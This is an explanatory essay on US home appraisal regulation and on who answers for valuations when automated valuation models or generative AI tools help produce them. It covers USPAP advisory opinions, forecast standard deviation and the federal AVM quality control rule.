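# Who answers for an AI-generated expert judgment: the case of property appraisal

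## How appraisals are regulated and where models came in

An appraisal is a professional's opinion of what a property is worth. Most Americans encounter one when they borrow to buy a house, because the lender hires an appraiser to check that the house would cover the debt if the borrower stopped paying. US appraisers hold a state license, follow published standards and sign a certification, in which they attest to their independence and method and accept responsibility for the figure. Anyone who thinks the figure is wrong has a named person to pursue. Computer models have produced competing figures for more than twenty years without anyone signing them, and AI that writes text now drafts parts of the reports that appraisers sign. American law has only partly settled who is responsible for the value in those cases, which makes home appraisal a useful example for other professions whose opinions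 a machine can now write.

### Who orders an appraisal, and how an appraiser reaches a value

The lender orders the appraisal, often through an appraisal management company, which assigns the work to local appraisers. The borrower usually pays the fee. Buyers may read the report and be reassured by it, but the appraiser's client is the lender. A lender that wants to close a loan would prefer a high valuation, so it may be tempted to pressure the appraiser. The federal bank regulators' joint guidelines of 2010, published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), allow a lender to discuss its needs with the appraiser but forbid undue pressure.

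Lenders use the appraised value to calculate the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan divided by the property's value. A buyer who borrows $400,000 against a $500,000 house has a ratio of 80%. If the appraiser values the house at $450,000, the ratio rises to 89%, and the lender may reduce the loan, charge more for it or ask for a bigger down payment.

For an ordinary house, the appraiser relies mainly on sales comparison, which means finding similar houses that sold recently nearby and adjusting each price for the differences. Suppose the house being appraised has a garage, and a similar house two streets away sold last month for $480,000 without one. If the appraiser judges that buyers in the area pay about $20,000 for a garage, that sale indicates a value of $480,000 + $20,000 = $500,000. If the sold house had a pool worth $15,000 that the appraised house lacked, the appraiser would subtract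 that amount. The appraiser repeats this for several sales, checks the result where it makes sense against the cost of rebuilding or the rent the house could earn, and settles on one figure. Most of the judgment goes into deciding which houses count as similar, what the garage is worth, and how much weight each sale deserves, and a competent critic can challenge any of these decisions.

### From Congress to the state board

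In the 1980s hundreds of savings-and-loan associations, lenders that specialized in home mortgages, failed, and inflated valuations had helped them make bad loans. Congress responded in 1989 with the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act. The part that governs appraisals is Title XI. As the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC explain in *Real Estate Appraisals* (2019), its purpose is that appraisals behind federally related lending follow uniform standards and come from people who have shown their competence and whose conduct somebody supervises. (The OCC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

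Congress divided the regulation of appraisals among several bodies. The federal banking agencies decide when the lenders they supervise need an appraisal, and they require those appraisals to at least be in writing, comply with the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP) and be reviewed. The Appraisal Standards Board of the Appraisal Foundation, a private nonprofit, writes USPAP, and another of the Foundation's boards sets the minimum qualifications for appraisers. The states license appraisers, enforce USPAP against them and discipline them. The Appraisal Subcommittee, a small federal body, inspects the state programs. States have a strong reason to comply, because appraisers from a noncompliant state cannot work on federally related loans.

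A private board writes USPAP, the appraisal standards, which have the force of law. When California amended its rules in 2025, Jeremy Baggott, an appraiser, objected that this arrangement made the publisher of USPAP in effect "a fourth branch of state government." The California Bureau of Real Estate Appraisers rejected the objection in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). State law requires the Bureau to adopt USPAP together with later amendments, so each new edition binds Californian appraisers without a new state rulemaking. The same board therefore wrote the profession's main guidance on AI, Advisory Opinion 41, in 2026.

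Discipline, the last step in the chain, happens on a small scale. The Nebraska Real Property Appraiser Board reported in *The Nebraska Appraiser* (2026) that it received three grievances against appraisers between January and March 2026. In the same months it dismissed three grievances and disciplined nobody. One quarter in one small state is thin evidence about the whole system, though Nebraska was one of only four states to earn an "excellent" rating for both its appraiser and its management-company programs in the Subcommittee's latest reviews. Large buyers of mortgages also send complaints to the boards. Fannie Mae, one of the two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, refers appraisers to their state when it sees a pattern of unsupported work.

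### Appraisal, evaluation, model output

Many loans never go through this chain. For home loans of $400,000 or less, a federally regulated lender may use an evaluation, a simpler estimate of market value, in place of an appraisal. The agencies raised that threshold from $250,000 in 2019, the first change since 1994. It applies to the size of the loan, not the price of the house, so a $400,000 loan on the $500,000 house with the garage is exempt but a $410,000 loan is not. Loans that qualify for sale to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac are exempt from the agencies' requirement at any size and follow the rules of those two companies, which sometimes waive the appraisal. Higher-priced mortgages have separate appraisal requirements, which in 2026 exempt only loans of $34,200 or less, according to the CFPB's *Agencies Announce Dollar Thresholds for Smaller Loan Exemption from Appraisal Requirements*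 (2025).

Federal law does not require the person who prepares an evaluation to be licensed or to follow USPAP, and that person is often a bank employee. Under the 2010 guidelines, the bank should still record the property's location and actual physical condition, how it confirmed that condition, its analysis and its data sources. If a person did the work, the bank should also record that person's name and signature.

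Evaluations can be prepared by people who answer to no state board. The Appraisal Institute's *Modernizing Mortgage Valuation Practices Consistent with Safety, Soundness, and Consumer Protection* (2026), a letter to the regulators that four other appraisers' bodies signed, complains that evaluations have "no disciplinary process for bad actors." The signatories compete with the people who do evaluations, and their further claim that evaluations have no official standards is hard to reconcile with the guidelines. They have a point about discipline, though. A bank examiner can fault the bank, but nobody can take away a license that the preparer never needed. A licensed appraiser who does an evaluation, by contrast, carries the full set of duties, because USPAP treats the evaluation as an appraisal. By the letter's count, only 15 states let appraisers do evaluations without treating them as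 appraisals.

An automated valuation model (AVM) is a computer program that estimates a property's value from data, usually with some measure of confidence. Under the FDIC's *Interagency Guidance Appraisal and Evaluation Guidelines*, a lender cannot substitute that estimate for an appraisal where the loan requires one. The estimate is not an evaluation by itself either, because an evaluation must address the property's actual condition. If a model assumes "average" condition, the bank must add an inspection or some other evidence. Since October 2025, a federal rule has also required lenders to keep quality controls on the AVMs they use in home lending.

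In March 2026 President Trump ordered the agencies to consider wider use of AI valuation tools and fewer appraisals on low-risk loans (*Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit*, Federal Register, 2026). Bankers' groups then asked for an appraisal threshold of $625,000 that would rise every year (*ABA, associations give recommendations for improving home appraisal regulations*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026). In their letter, the appraisers put the bankers' request at $650,000 and ask the agencies to study the effects of the last increase before raising the threshold again.

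### How a model values a house

The builders of an AVM start with past sales, tax rolls and listings, which record each house's floor area, lot, age, location and price. They then fit several smaller models to those records. One might be a regression, a formula that estimates how much an extra bathroom or a hundred extra square feet has added to prices in past sales. Another might update the house's last sale price using a local price index. A third can work rather like an appraiser, by comparing the house with others nearby. *AVMs 101*, in which the vendor Insight Data Solutions explains its own product, describes an algorithm that ranks the target house against neighbors that have recently sold or come up for sale. The program combines the models' results into one estimate. If the records include garages, the model can use statistics to arrive at something like the appraiser's $20,000.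 If they don't, the estimate leaves out the garage, since nobody visits the house.

Next the builders measure how far off the model tends to be. They run it on houses that have just sold, before those prices enter its data, because a model that has already absorbed the answers will look better than it is. For each house the error is

v = (model value − sale price) / sale price

and the spread of the errors over n houses is the forecast standard deviation, or FSD:

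FSD = √( Σv² / (n − 1) )

If a model's errors on four test houses are +10%, −10%, +5% and −5%, their squares add up to 0.025. Dividing that by three and taking the square root gives an FSD of about 9%. Real tests use far more sales, and vendors try to fit each new house's FSD to its type and market, so a suburban house among many like it should get a lower FSD than a farmhouse.

If a model values a property at $500,000 with an FSD of 10%, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the property's value is between $450,000 and $550,000, and about a 95% chance that it is between $400,000 and $600,000. (*FSD (forecast standard deviation)*, a glossary entry from the vendor Clear Capital, gives 68.3% for the narrower range.) These odds assume that errors follow a bell curve, but large errors may be more common than a bell curve predicts.

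The bottom of the range matters most to the lender with $400,000 at stake. On the same assumption, the chance that the house is worth less than the loan is a little over 2%. With the same $500,000 estimate but an FSD of 20%, the chance is about 16%.

A lender can check a vendor's FSD for itself. *Metrics Matter*, a 2005 article by Gordon, then Freddie Mac's director of collateral modeling, describes the test. The lender takes sales too recent to appear in public records and counts how many of the prices fall within one FSD of the model's value. If well under 68% do, the vendor has understated the uncertainty. Gordon also warned that many vendors reported confidence as letters or as scores from 1 to 100 with no firm link to expected error. Freddie Mac's own model, Home Value Explorer, did link its ratings to expected error (an FSD of 13% or less earned a "high" rating), but Freddie Mac withdrew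 the model from lenders after July 2025, according to AFR Services' *Freddie Mac to Retire Home Value Explorer (HVE)*.

The industry took about twenty years to resolve the confusion over confidence scores. In April 2026 MISMO (2026), the mortgage industry's standards organization, gave final status to a Common Confidence Score, which six vendors already use. According to the Chrisman Commentary (2026), the score is the probability that the model's value falls within 10% of the true market value. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, a forecast standard deviation (FSD) of 10% corresponds to a score of about 68, and an FSD of 20% to about 38.

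A common scale makes models easier to compare but not more accurate. The Appraisal Institute's *MISMO's AVM Confidence Score + Upcoming Rent Control Webinar* (2026), a members' newsletter, lists conditions that should lower confidence: thin or fast-changing markets, unusual houses, and stale or faulty records. No score will flag a defect that is missing from the data. If a house on a well-documented street has a cracked foundation that no database records, the model treats the house as sound, and the score may be excellent.

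### Generative AI inside the signed report

Automated valuation models were developed as a substitute for the appraiser, whereas generative AI has come in as a tool that appraisers use on reports they will sign themselves. They use it for the tedious work of describing the neighborhood, summarizing market conditions and explaining adjustments. The Appraisal Institute's newsletter offers members software from Aivre that automates report writing and, according to the company, speeds it up by more than 80%. National Mortgage News' *AI disruption, UAD 3.6 rules bring upgrades to appraisal tech* (2026) describes other uses of AI. One firm's software analyzes photographs of a property and fills in the fields of a standard data report, and another's checks finished appraisals against public records and listings.

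A lender can test the error rate of an AVM's estimates, but a paragraph drafted by a language model has no comparable error rate. If the model writes that garages in an area add $20,000 to a home's value, a reader can't tell whether sales support the claim without looking them up. According to the Nebraska board's account of a session on AI at an April 2026 conference of state appraiser regulators, the appraiser has to do that checking and is responsible for the accuracy of any AI-supplied information in the appraisal.

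### Four ways to answer for a value

Responsible in what sense, though? To answer for a valuation can mean any of four things, and they often fall to different people.

Answering for an appraisal can mean explaining the opinion. For example, a lender's reviewer asks why the garage is worth $20,000, and the appraiser opens the workfile (the records that USPAP requires appraisers to keep) and shows pairs of local sales with and without garages. It can also mean facing discipline. Someone complains that a sale in the report never happened, the state board investigates, and the appraiser may lose their license.

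It can also mean paying damages. For example, an appraiser might overstate the floor area by 400 square feet, causing the lender to lend too much and sue. The appraiser would pay any damages, or more likely the appraiser's errors-and-omissions insurance would, since it covers professionals against their own mistakes.

Answering for an appraisal can also mean bearing the loss, even if no one made a mistake. If a borrower stops paying with $400,000 still owed and the house sells for $370,000 because prices have dropped, the lender loses $30,000 plus its costs, even though the appraisal was sound when it was made. Lenders can shift this kind of loss by contract. When a lender sells a loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, much of the risk goes with it, but the lender may have to buy the loan back if the appraisal did not meet the loan buyer's standards. Class Valuation, an appraisal management company,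 now sells protection against these buybacks. According to National Mortgage News, it checks appraisals with a mix of AI analysis and human review and takes on the buyback risk for those that qualify. The appraiser who signed would still answer to the state board.

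## The view that the person who signs answers for everything

Appraisers and the people who write their standards mostly give the same answer when a model has helped to produce a valuation: whoever signed the report is responsible for it. The Appraisal Standards Board, which writes USPAP, gets there in a few steps. USPAP puts duties on people who act as appraisers. Software has no license and owes nobody a professional duty, so it can neither keep those rules nor break them. An appraisal still has to comply, so somebody has to make it comply, and that can only be the appraiser. In the second draft of Advisory Opinion 41, its guidance on technology, the board wrote that "compliance with USPAP is solely the appraiser's responsibility." (The Nebraska Real Property Appraiser Board reprinted that draft, dated March 12, 2026, in its meeting papers.)

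This view rests largely on USPAP's definition of "assignment results" as the opinions and conclusions that an appraiser develops in a job. The board reasons that only an appraiser can develop them. Anything a model produces, whether a value, a list of comparable sales or a paragraph about the neighborhood, is only information until an appraiser has examined it and decided how to use it. An appraiser who copies a model's $500,000 into a report without any analysis of their own has broken USPAP, even if the house is worth $500,000.

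The word "solely" refers only to compliance with USPAP, which state boards enforce, so it determines who must explain the report and who faces discipline. It does not determine who pays damages, which the courts decide, or who bears the loss on a bad loan, which depends largely on contracts.

### What the signature commits the appraiser to

Every appraisal report contains a certification, and USPAP sets most of its content. The appraiser certifies that, to the best of their knowledge and belief, the facts are true and the analysis and opinions are their own and unbiased. They disclose any interest in the property and certify that their pay does not depend on reaching a particular value. They also state whether they inspected the property, name anyone who gave significant help with the appraisal, and certify that the work followed USPAP. An appraiser who signs accepts responsibility for the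 value and for the contents of the report. California's regulations also treat signing as accepting responsibility for the appraisal.

The phrase "to the best of my knowledge and belief" offers little protection to an appraiser whose software invented a sale. Other USPAP rules forbid substantial errors that significantly affect an appraisal, as well as careless work, including a series of small mistakes that together undermine the result. An appraiser can break these rules while believing everything in the report.

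The appraiser who signs also has duties during the appraisal itself. The Competency Rule requires appraisers to have the knowledge and experience to do the job. This can include knowledge of the analytical method, so an appraiser who relies on a regression must know how to interpret it. The Ethics Rule requires them to protect confidential information. They must also keep a workfile with enough data and documentation to support their conclusions, normally for at least five years.

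All these duties predate generative AI, and the board added none in 2026. An advisory opinion only illustrates how the existing rules apply. If a state board disciplines an appraiser over a paragraph that a chatbot made up, it will be for breaking the rules on competence, care or records.

### From Advisory Opinion 18 to Advisory Opinion 41

The board first took this position in 1998, in Advisory Opinion 18, on automated valuation models (AVMs). "The output of an AVM is not, by itself, an appraisal," it wrote, though an appraiser who found the output credible could use it as a basis for one. Before using a model, the appraiser had to have a basic understanding of how it worked and be able to use it properly. The appraiser also had to be satisfied that the model and its data were appropriate for the client's intended use of the appraisal, that the output was credible, and that it was reliable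 enough for the job.

One of the board's examples showed why the client's use mattered. An appraiser uses a model called Orange Box to value a suburban house for a lender considering a home equity line of credit. Another client then asks for a value on an identical house in the same subdivision, using Orange Box alone, because an employee is relocating and the house will soon be sold. The appraiser cannot assume that the model is adequate for the second job. The equity lender cares mostly about whether the homeowner can repay, so it can accept a rough value, while the relocation client will soon have money at stake that depends on the figure.

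Advisory Opinion 37, from 2018, extended the reasoning to smaller tools, such as regression software and the analysis functions in multiple listing services (the shared databases in which agents list homes for sale). In one of its examples, an appraiser buys software that calculates an adjustment for a swimming pool and its standard deviation. He doesn't know the term, guesses that a large standard deviation is a good sign, and uses the figure. The board concluded that he had broken the Competency Rule.

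Advisory Opinion 41 brings these topics into one document, adds generative AI, and covers appraisals of personal and intangible property as well as real estate. The Appraisal Standards Board adopted it on April 16, 2026, according to an Appraisal Foundation newsletter that the Nebraska Real Property Appraiser Board (2026) reprinted. Hogan (2026), the chief appraiser of the valuation firm Valligent, writes in *Why Advisory Opinion 41 Matters to Real Estate Appraisers* that the standards board has since retired Advisory Opinions 18 and 37. Hogan sums up the adopted opinion as "tools do not do appraisals; appraisers do," in much the same terms as the March draft.

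In the March draft, the board wrote that to be competent with a tool, an appraiser must know what it is for, recognize its limitations, understand at a functional level how it processes information, and evaluate whether its output is credible for the job in hand. For software that suggests a garage adjustment, the appraiser might need to know that it was built for suburban houses, that it cannot assess a garage's condition, and that it runs a regression on recent sales, and then check whether its answer roughly agrees with local pairs of sales.

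The board also distinguished two roles that a tool can have. As an analytical aid, it helps the appraiser apply a method, for example by running the regression or organizing the sales. The appraiser's job is then to use it competently, know its limits and judge the result. As a data source, it supplies information that the appraiser did not develop, and the appraiser's job is to decide whether that information is reliable and relevant. A chatbot that lists three recent sales and then works out an adjustment from them has both roles. It is a source for the sales and an aid for the arithmetic, and it may get one right and the other wrong.

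In one of its illustrations, the board oversimplifies by saying there is no difference between getting a capitalization rate (the ratio of a property's income to its price) from a generative AI tool and taking a published rate from a data vendor. It reasons that either way the appraiser receives information that someone else developed and has to evaluate it. The board is right about the duty, but the work of evaluating the two rates is very different. A published rate has a publisher, a date and usually a described method. A chatbot's rate may come from no survey at all, and the appraiser may have to find a published rate to check it.

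### The argument over "understand"

The board released a first draft in January 2026, and regulators such as the Texas Appraiser Licensing and Certification Board circulated the call for comments. The board received 37 letters. It described the response as strongly supportive and said many writers wanted the text adopted unchanged. The National Association of Appraisers (2026) backed both the new opinion and the retirement of the old ones. The Appraisers' Coalition of Washington (2026) agreed that a tool cannot comply with USPAP. The letters are not a poll of the profession, but at least these groups largely agreed on who answers for the report.

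The lines that drew the most comments said that an appraiser must "understand" a tool. In *NAR Comments on the Use of Technology in an Appraisal*, the National Association of Realtors (2026), the trade body for real estate agents, objected that this seemed to require knowing how a tool's makers had designed or trained it, and argued that appraisers cannot be expected to audit a model's architecture or training data. The objection matters to the whole view because a duty that no appraiser can meet would put every appraiser who uses AI in violation, and a state board could then choose whom to punish.

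The board agreed that the wording was too loose. In the second draft it set out the four requirements instead and explained that competence does not require the ability to design or build a system. Appraisers need not reverse engineer a tool unless the job makes that necessary, but before they rely on its output, they need to understand enough to tell when that output is appropriate. The National Association of Realtors welcomed the change. The dispute ended with a standard close to that of 1998, when the board said that an appraiser need not know a model's algorithm but should be able to describe its overall process.

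That standard suits regression better than it suits a language model. An appraiser with a functional understanding of regression can see from the output whether the relationship between garages and prices is strong or weak. With the same level of understanding of a language model, the appraiser knows that it produces plausible text, can miss recent local events and sometimes makes things up. That is good reason to suspect everything it writes, but it doesn't help the appraiser find which sentences are wrong. The appraiser therefore depends mostly on the last of the four requirements, evaluating the output, which can mean redoing much of the research.

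Commenters also questioned the word "intentionally," which the board had used in describing an appraiser who passes off a tool's output as their own results. They feared it would suggest a different threshold for an ethics violation than USPAP already sets, and the board agreed to review the wording. The written comment period for the second draft closed on April 13. The board adopted the opinion three days later, a week before the date it had offered for spoken comments.

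### One report, three uses of a model

Suppose an appraiser is valuing the house with the garage for a lender that plans to lend $410,000. She uses an AI tool to pick comparable sales, suggest adjustments and draft text. Traut writes in *AI Usage in Appraisals* that current tools can do all of this and can also judge a property's condition from photographs.

Her first duty is to protect confidential information, and it arises before she types anything. Without authorization, she may not give outsiders information that the lender has marked as confidential and that she could not have got elsewhere. Her own opinions about the property have the same protection, whether or not the lender has marked anything. She therefore has to find out where the tool stores and sends what she enters. If she cannot take reasonable steps to keep the information safe, she must not enter it. In the board's view,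 an appraiser who uses a system she knows may leak confidential information may be guilty of gross negligence. The risk is easy to overlook at the end of the job, when she might paste the finished report, which contains her opinion of value, into a chatbot to catch typing errors.

The tool proposes five comparable sales. The appraiser checks each against the listing service or the public record to confirm that the sale happened, that the price is right and that the house has the features the tool lists. She also has to look for sales the tool left out, which is harder because there is no entry to check. She can do this by running her own search and comparing the two lists. The board similarly advises appraisers to compare a tool's data with other credible sources and, where necessary, to repeat the analysis by a method they understand and control.

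Next comes the garage. The tool suggests an adjustment of $35,000, with a standard error of $15,000. By the usual rule of thumb, the range that fits the data runs two standard errors either way:

$35,000 ± 2 × $15,000 = $5,000 to $65,000

An estimate that imprecise cannot support an adjustment by itself. The appraiser's own pairs of local sales suggest an adjustment of about $20,000, which values the house at $500,000 and makes the $410,000 loan 82% of its value. The tool's figure would value the house at $515,000 and put the loan just under 80%. Lenders usually require mortgage insurance above 80%, so an unchecked adjustment could determine whether the borrower pays for it.

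Her workfile has to show how she reached her conclusion. If she relies on the tool's output, the file should contain enough to show how she used it, which may include the output, the data she gave the tool, her prompts and her reasoning. She does not normally need the tool's code. Saving the output matters more than it would for a spreadsheet, because the same prompt may produce a different output next month. The board had already warned in Advisory Opinion 37 that a vendor might change its algorithm and leave the appraiser unable to reproduce a result. She rejected the $35,000, so she may need only a short note explaining why, depending on whether other appraisers and the lender would have expected her to consider it.

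Drafted text is the least clear case, because the appraiser has to decide which sentences make claims about the market. Software that only formats the report, corrects grammar or writes text unrelated to the conclusions needs no record in the workfile and no mention in the report. But a sentence such as "demand in this neighborhood is stable" is a finding about the market, even in a descriptive passage, and needs the same treatment as the garage adjustment. In a related example from the board, an appraiser asks a generative AI tool what is driving demand in an area, knowing that it sometimes omits recent local developments. She may not rely on its answer alone.

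An appraiser who has tested a tool thoroughly on one job can count those tests toward the next if they are still current and the new property raises the same problem. In Advisory Opinion 18 the board considered an appraiser who had built a sound regression model and a friend who wanted to use it in a different market. The friend could use it only after independent testing there.

### Does the report have to mention the model?

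Under the March draft, an appraiser must disclose the use of a tool only when leaving it out would make the report unclear or misleading. A spreadsheet whose formulas the appraiser wrote needs no mention. A proprietary algorithm or a generative AI system may need to be mentioned so that readers can understand how its output affected the conclusions. In the garage example, an appraiser who took the tool's figure would probably have to explain that, while one who rejected it and used her own paired sales probably would not. A client can require disclosure by contract, but the board treats that as a business matter outside USPAP.

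The American Society of Appraisers (2026) asks for more. Its statement on AI, in effect since January 28, 2026, says that when an appraiser relies directly on AI for any part of the research or analysis, the use "should be addressed in the appropriate section of the report." The board's older guidance on automated valuation models was also stricter. Advisory Opinion 18 told appraisers to cite the name and version of the software and briefly describe its methods. Under the March draft, the version is only something an appraiser may consider disclosing, although it has become harder to see how the tools work.

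The view does imply that appraisers need to disclose little about their software. If the signer is responsible for every figure regardless of its source, the reader has no more need to know about the software than about the calculator. But a lender reading a hundred reports has a separate reason to ask. If the same tool chose the comparable sales in all of them, a fault in the tool could push many values in the same direction, and the lender would see no sign of the common cause in the signed reports.

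USPAP requires the signer to name in the certification each individual who provided significant appraisal assistance. A trainee who chose the comparable sales and calculated the adjustments would have to be named. Software is not an individual, so the rule probably does not cover software that did the same work, although the March draft does not address this directly. The different treatment makes sense for discipline, since a state board can question a trainee, who may hold a credential of their own. It is an odd way to inform the lender, who learns that a person helped with the analysis but may never learn that a program did most of it.

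### The case for a single answerable person

The best argument for this arrangement is that a homeowner or lender who thinks a value is wrong needs to know only whose name is on the report to make a complaint. The state board does not have to work out which paragraphs came from the appraiser and which from the software, which may be impossible once the appraiser has edited the text. In one illustration the board compares a formula error that the appraiser made in a spreadsheet with an inaccurate output from generative AI. The appraiser is responsible if relying on either leads to a result that isn't credible. Without that rule, appraisers could defend themselves by blaming the software, and this would most help those who had checked the least.

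The signer is also often the only person in the process with access to the house. The maker of a model knows how it does on average over thousands of sales, and the lender sees a file, but an appraiser who visits can, with little extra effort, find a cracked foundation that no database records. It makes sense to put the duty on whoever can most easily catch the error, provided that the signer really does visit and check. Whether people reliably catch a machine's mistakes is a question for experiments, and a standard that requires them to do so cannot settle it.

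The idea that appraisers answer for what they decide to rely on predates AI. A signer who relies on work by someone who does not sign is responsible for that decision, and must have a reasonable basis for believing that the other person is competent and no reason to doubt the work. Advisory Opinion 41 applies nearly the same test to software. The comparison is imperfect, because an appraiser can ask a trainee why they chose a sale and judge the answer, whereas a language model's explanation of its choice may be no more reliable than the choice itself.

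Holding appraisers responsible may also improve the tools. Appraisers who could lose a license over a bad adjustment have reason to prefer software that shows the sales behind each one, and vendors who want their business have reason to build such software. This depends on appraisers having a real choice of tools and on state boards acting on complaints.

Most of the people who argue for this view have something to gain from it. Appraisers' associations benefit from a rule under which no model can replace an appraiser. Vendors benefit because the rule makes the user responsible for the software's output. Hogan writes that treating model output as an input "aligns directly with our mission at Veros and Valligent," and Veros sells automated valuation models. This doesn't make the arguments wrong, but the agreement among these groups would be stronger evidence if any of them stood to lose from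 the rule.

### When the signer did not choose the tool

The argument from choice works only if the signer has a choice. Lenders and appraisal management companies assign the work, and they can specify the software. Advisory Opinion 18 describes a hypothetical client who wants to cut costs and tells an appraiser to base the value on a model called Blue Box. The client says the appraiser needs to know only that the model makes thirteen adjustments, and the model's developer thinks appraisers could not understand the technology anyway. If the appraiser signs and the adjustments are wrong, the appraiser answers to the state board despite having had the least say.

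The board replies that the appraiser still chose to sign. The appraiser in the Blue Box example should learn how the model works and decide whether its output is credible. If they can't, they should raise it with the client, who may agree to a different scope of work. Otherwise the appraiser should turn the job down. The 2026 draft applies the same rule whether a client requires a tool or forbids one. A client might ban AI altogether without realizing that the local listing service uses it to classify properties. If the ban rules out the only credible source of sales, the appraiser must not take the assignment on those terms.

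This view is hard to fault as a statement of professional duty. A doctor who cannot treat a patient safely under an insurer's conditions should not go ahead and then blame the insurer. But the view is weaker as a way to protect the public, because an appraiser who refuses an assignment loses the fee, while the client may only have to call someone less careful. Advisory Opinion 41 applies to appraisers, so a lender that insists on an unsuitable tool does not violate it.

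Refusal doesn't help when the appraiser doesn't know that a model is involved. The American Society of Appraisers points out that anyone who uses the internet for research has probably used AI, even if only behind the scenes. A listing service's classifier might label finished basements as living space in hundreds of records, and appraisers all over the county would pick up the same error. Defenders of the view can reply that county records have always contained mistakes and appraisers have always had to verify the facts that matter. That is fair for the house being appraised, which the appraiser can measure, but appraisers usually depend on the records for the comparable sales.

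The board comes close to conceding the limit in another illustration, which asks whether an appraiser may use a tool whose process might contain "an error that the appraiser may or may not be able to detect." The board answers yes, and says the appraiser is responsible for using the information in a way that produces credible results. The signer can explain the decision to rely on such a tool by showing what tests they ran and what they compared it with. They cannot explain the error, and disciplining them will not remove it from the software that other appraisers still use. If, as a defender can reply, the signer promised only reasonable care, then some bad values will come from signers who did everything right, and the injured party cannot blame the signer for those.

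A client can also get a value from a licensed appraiser without any appraiser signing for it. In Advisory Opinion 18 the board allowed an appraiser to run a model for a client only as its operator, entering the details the client supplied and passing on the result. This did not count as performing an appraisal, and the board told appraisers in that role to give no opinion on whether the figure was credible and to attach no certification.

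## The view that the lender or investor who relies on a model answers for it

When a lender takes a value straight from a model, no appraiser signs it and no state board can act against anyone's license. The usual answer is that the institution relying on the value is responsible for it, and no individual has to sign. The lender chose the model, made the decision and stands to lose money if the house is worth less than the loan. It should therefore control the model's quality, and its regulator should make sure that it does.

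One argument for this view is that a large lender is better placed than an appraiser to catch a faulty model. Suppose a model with an FSD of 10% values a house at $500,000, and the house sells for $455,000. The model may be working as its vendor promised, since errors of that size are common at that FSD. Finding out whether it is doing worse than promised requires comparing hundreds of its values with sale prices. A large lender can make that comparison and, if the results are bad, drop the model for every loan at once, while an appraiser checking one house can do neither.

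Making the lender or investor answer for the model works only if that institution can test the model and loses money when the model is wrong. Often one of these conditions is missing.

### What the AVM rule requires

Congress took this approach to AVMs in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis. The act added quality control standards for AVMs to Title XI, the 1989 law on appraisal regulation. Six federal agencies took fourteen years to write the rule implementing the standards. The agencies, including the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, proposed a version in June 2023. They received about 50 comments and adopted it largely as proposed, according to the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). Lenders have had to comply since October 1, 2025.

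The rule applies to mortgage originators, the people and companies paid to take mortgage applications, help consumers get mortgages or negotiate the terms. It also applies to secondary market issuers, such as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bundle mortgages into securities for investors. Lenders that aren't banks are covered too, and the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general share enforcement. The home must be a consumer's main residence, which excludes vacation homes, and have one to four units. Condominiums and manufactured homes qualify. The rule applies whatever the loan is for, even if an owner mortgages the family home to finance a restaurant.

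What the institution uses the value for matters more. The rule covers decisions to make a loan, change its terms or end it. If a bank runs an AVM on a customer's house, sees that the value has fallen and freezes the customer's home equity line, it has made a credit decision, and the model must meet the standards. If the bank runs the same model only to monitor its existing loans, the rule doesn't apply. Some commenters wanted loan modifications left out because extra compliance costs could fall on borrowers who were already in trouble, but the agencies kept them in.

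For the decisions it covers, an institution must adopt and maintain policies, practices, procedures and control systems so that its AVMs meet quality standards designed to:

1. ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates;
2. guard against anyone manipulating the data;
3. seek to avoid conflicts of interest;
4. provide for reviews and for tests on random samples;
5. comply with applicable nondiscrimination laws.

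Congress wrote the first four factors, and the agencies added the fifth under their power to include others they thought appropriate. They left the details to each institution. A lender might meet the second factor by stopping loan officers from editing a house's floor area and rerunning the model until the value is high enough. It might meet the third by making sure that employees whose pay depends on closing loans don't choose the model. The proposed text left the words "seek to" out of the third factor. The agencies restored them after two commenters pointed out that Congress had included them, so a lender must make an effort to avoid conflicts but need not succeed every time.

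### Why the agencies set no numbers

The five factors don't set a minimum accuracy for the models lenders use. Some commenters wanted such a requirement and asked for fixed testing and validation standards, standardized confidence scores and a common reporting format. One pointed out that community banks might prefer simple instructions.

The agencies refused because lenders differ in size and in the risks they take, and because models change too quickly for a fixed standard to stay useful. They also reasoned that a detailed rule would cost more to follow and that Dodd-Frank doesn't require one. Most commenters agreed.

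These are decent reasons not to impose one error limit on everyone. A limit strict enough for a suburban subdivision would rule out AVMs in farm country. But the agencies could have required each lender to write down its own limit and what it will do when a model exceeds it, and their reasons don't count against that. MISMO's Common Confidence Score has since given the industry the standardized score that commenters asked for, but the rule doesn't require lenders to use it or to set a minimum score.

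The fourth factor shows how much this leaves open. A lender must test random samples, but the agencies don't say how many values to sample, what counts as an error or how many errors are too many. Suppose a lender calls a value grossly wrong if it is more than 20% too high. If a share p of all the model's values are grossly wrong, the chance that a random sample of n values contains at least one of them is

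1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of values contain gross errors, a lender that checks a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one. If 1% do, the chance falls to about 45%, and the lender would need a sample of about 300 to get back to 95%.

A lender also can't judge a model's error rate from one bad value. A 5% error rate produces three gross errors in a sample of 60 on average, but the number varies a lot by chance. A lender that investigates only when it finds three or more would fail to investigate this model about 42% of the time. Even a lender that finds three can conclude only that the true rate is probably between 1% and 14%. Two lenders could use the same faulty model, test it in good faith, reach opposite conclusions and both comply with the rule.

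Testing costs money too. When a house has just sold, the lender can compare the model's value with the sale price. A refinanced house has no new sale price, so the lender may need an appraisal for comparison. Freddie Mac says borrowers save $300 to $700 in fees by skipping an appraisal. At those prices, 60 appraisals would cost $18,000 to $42,000, and 300 would cost $90,000 to $210,000. A national lender can easily afford that. A small bank that uses a model on 150 loans a year couldn't assemble a sample of 300 in a year even if it tested every loan.

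### Models that the lender did not build

Many lenders use a vendor's AVM, and several commenters told the agencies that the rule would put the burden on the wrong party. Some wanted it to apply to the companies that build the models. Commenters said small lenders couldn't see a vendor's data or methods and didn't have staff who could assess them. One said credit unions lacked the bargaining power to examine a proprietary algorithm. These comments were mostly about tests for discrimination, but the sampling arithmetic suggests that the complaint applies to accuracy as well.

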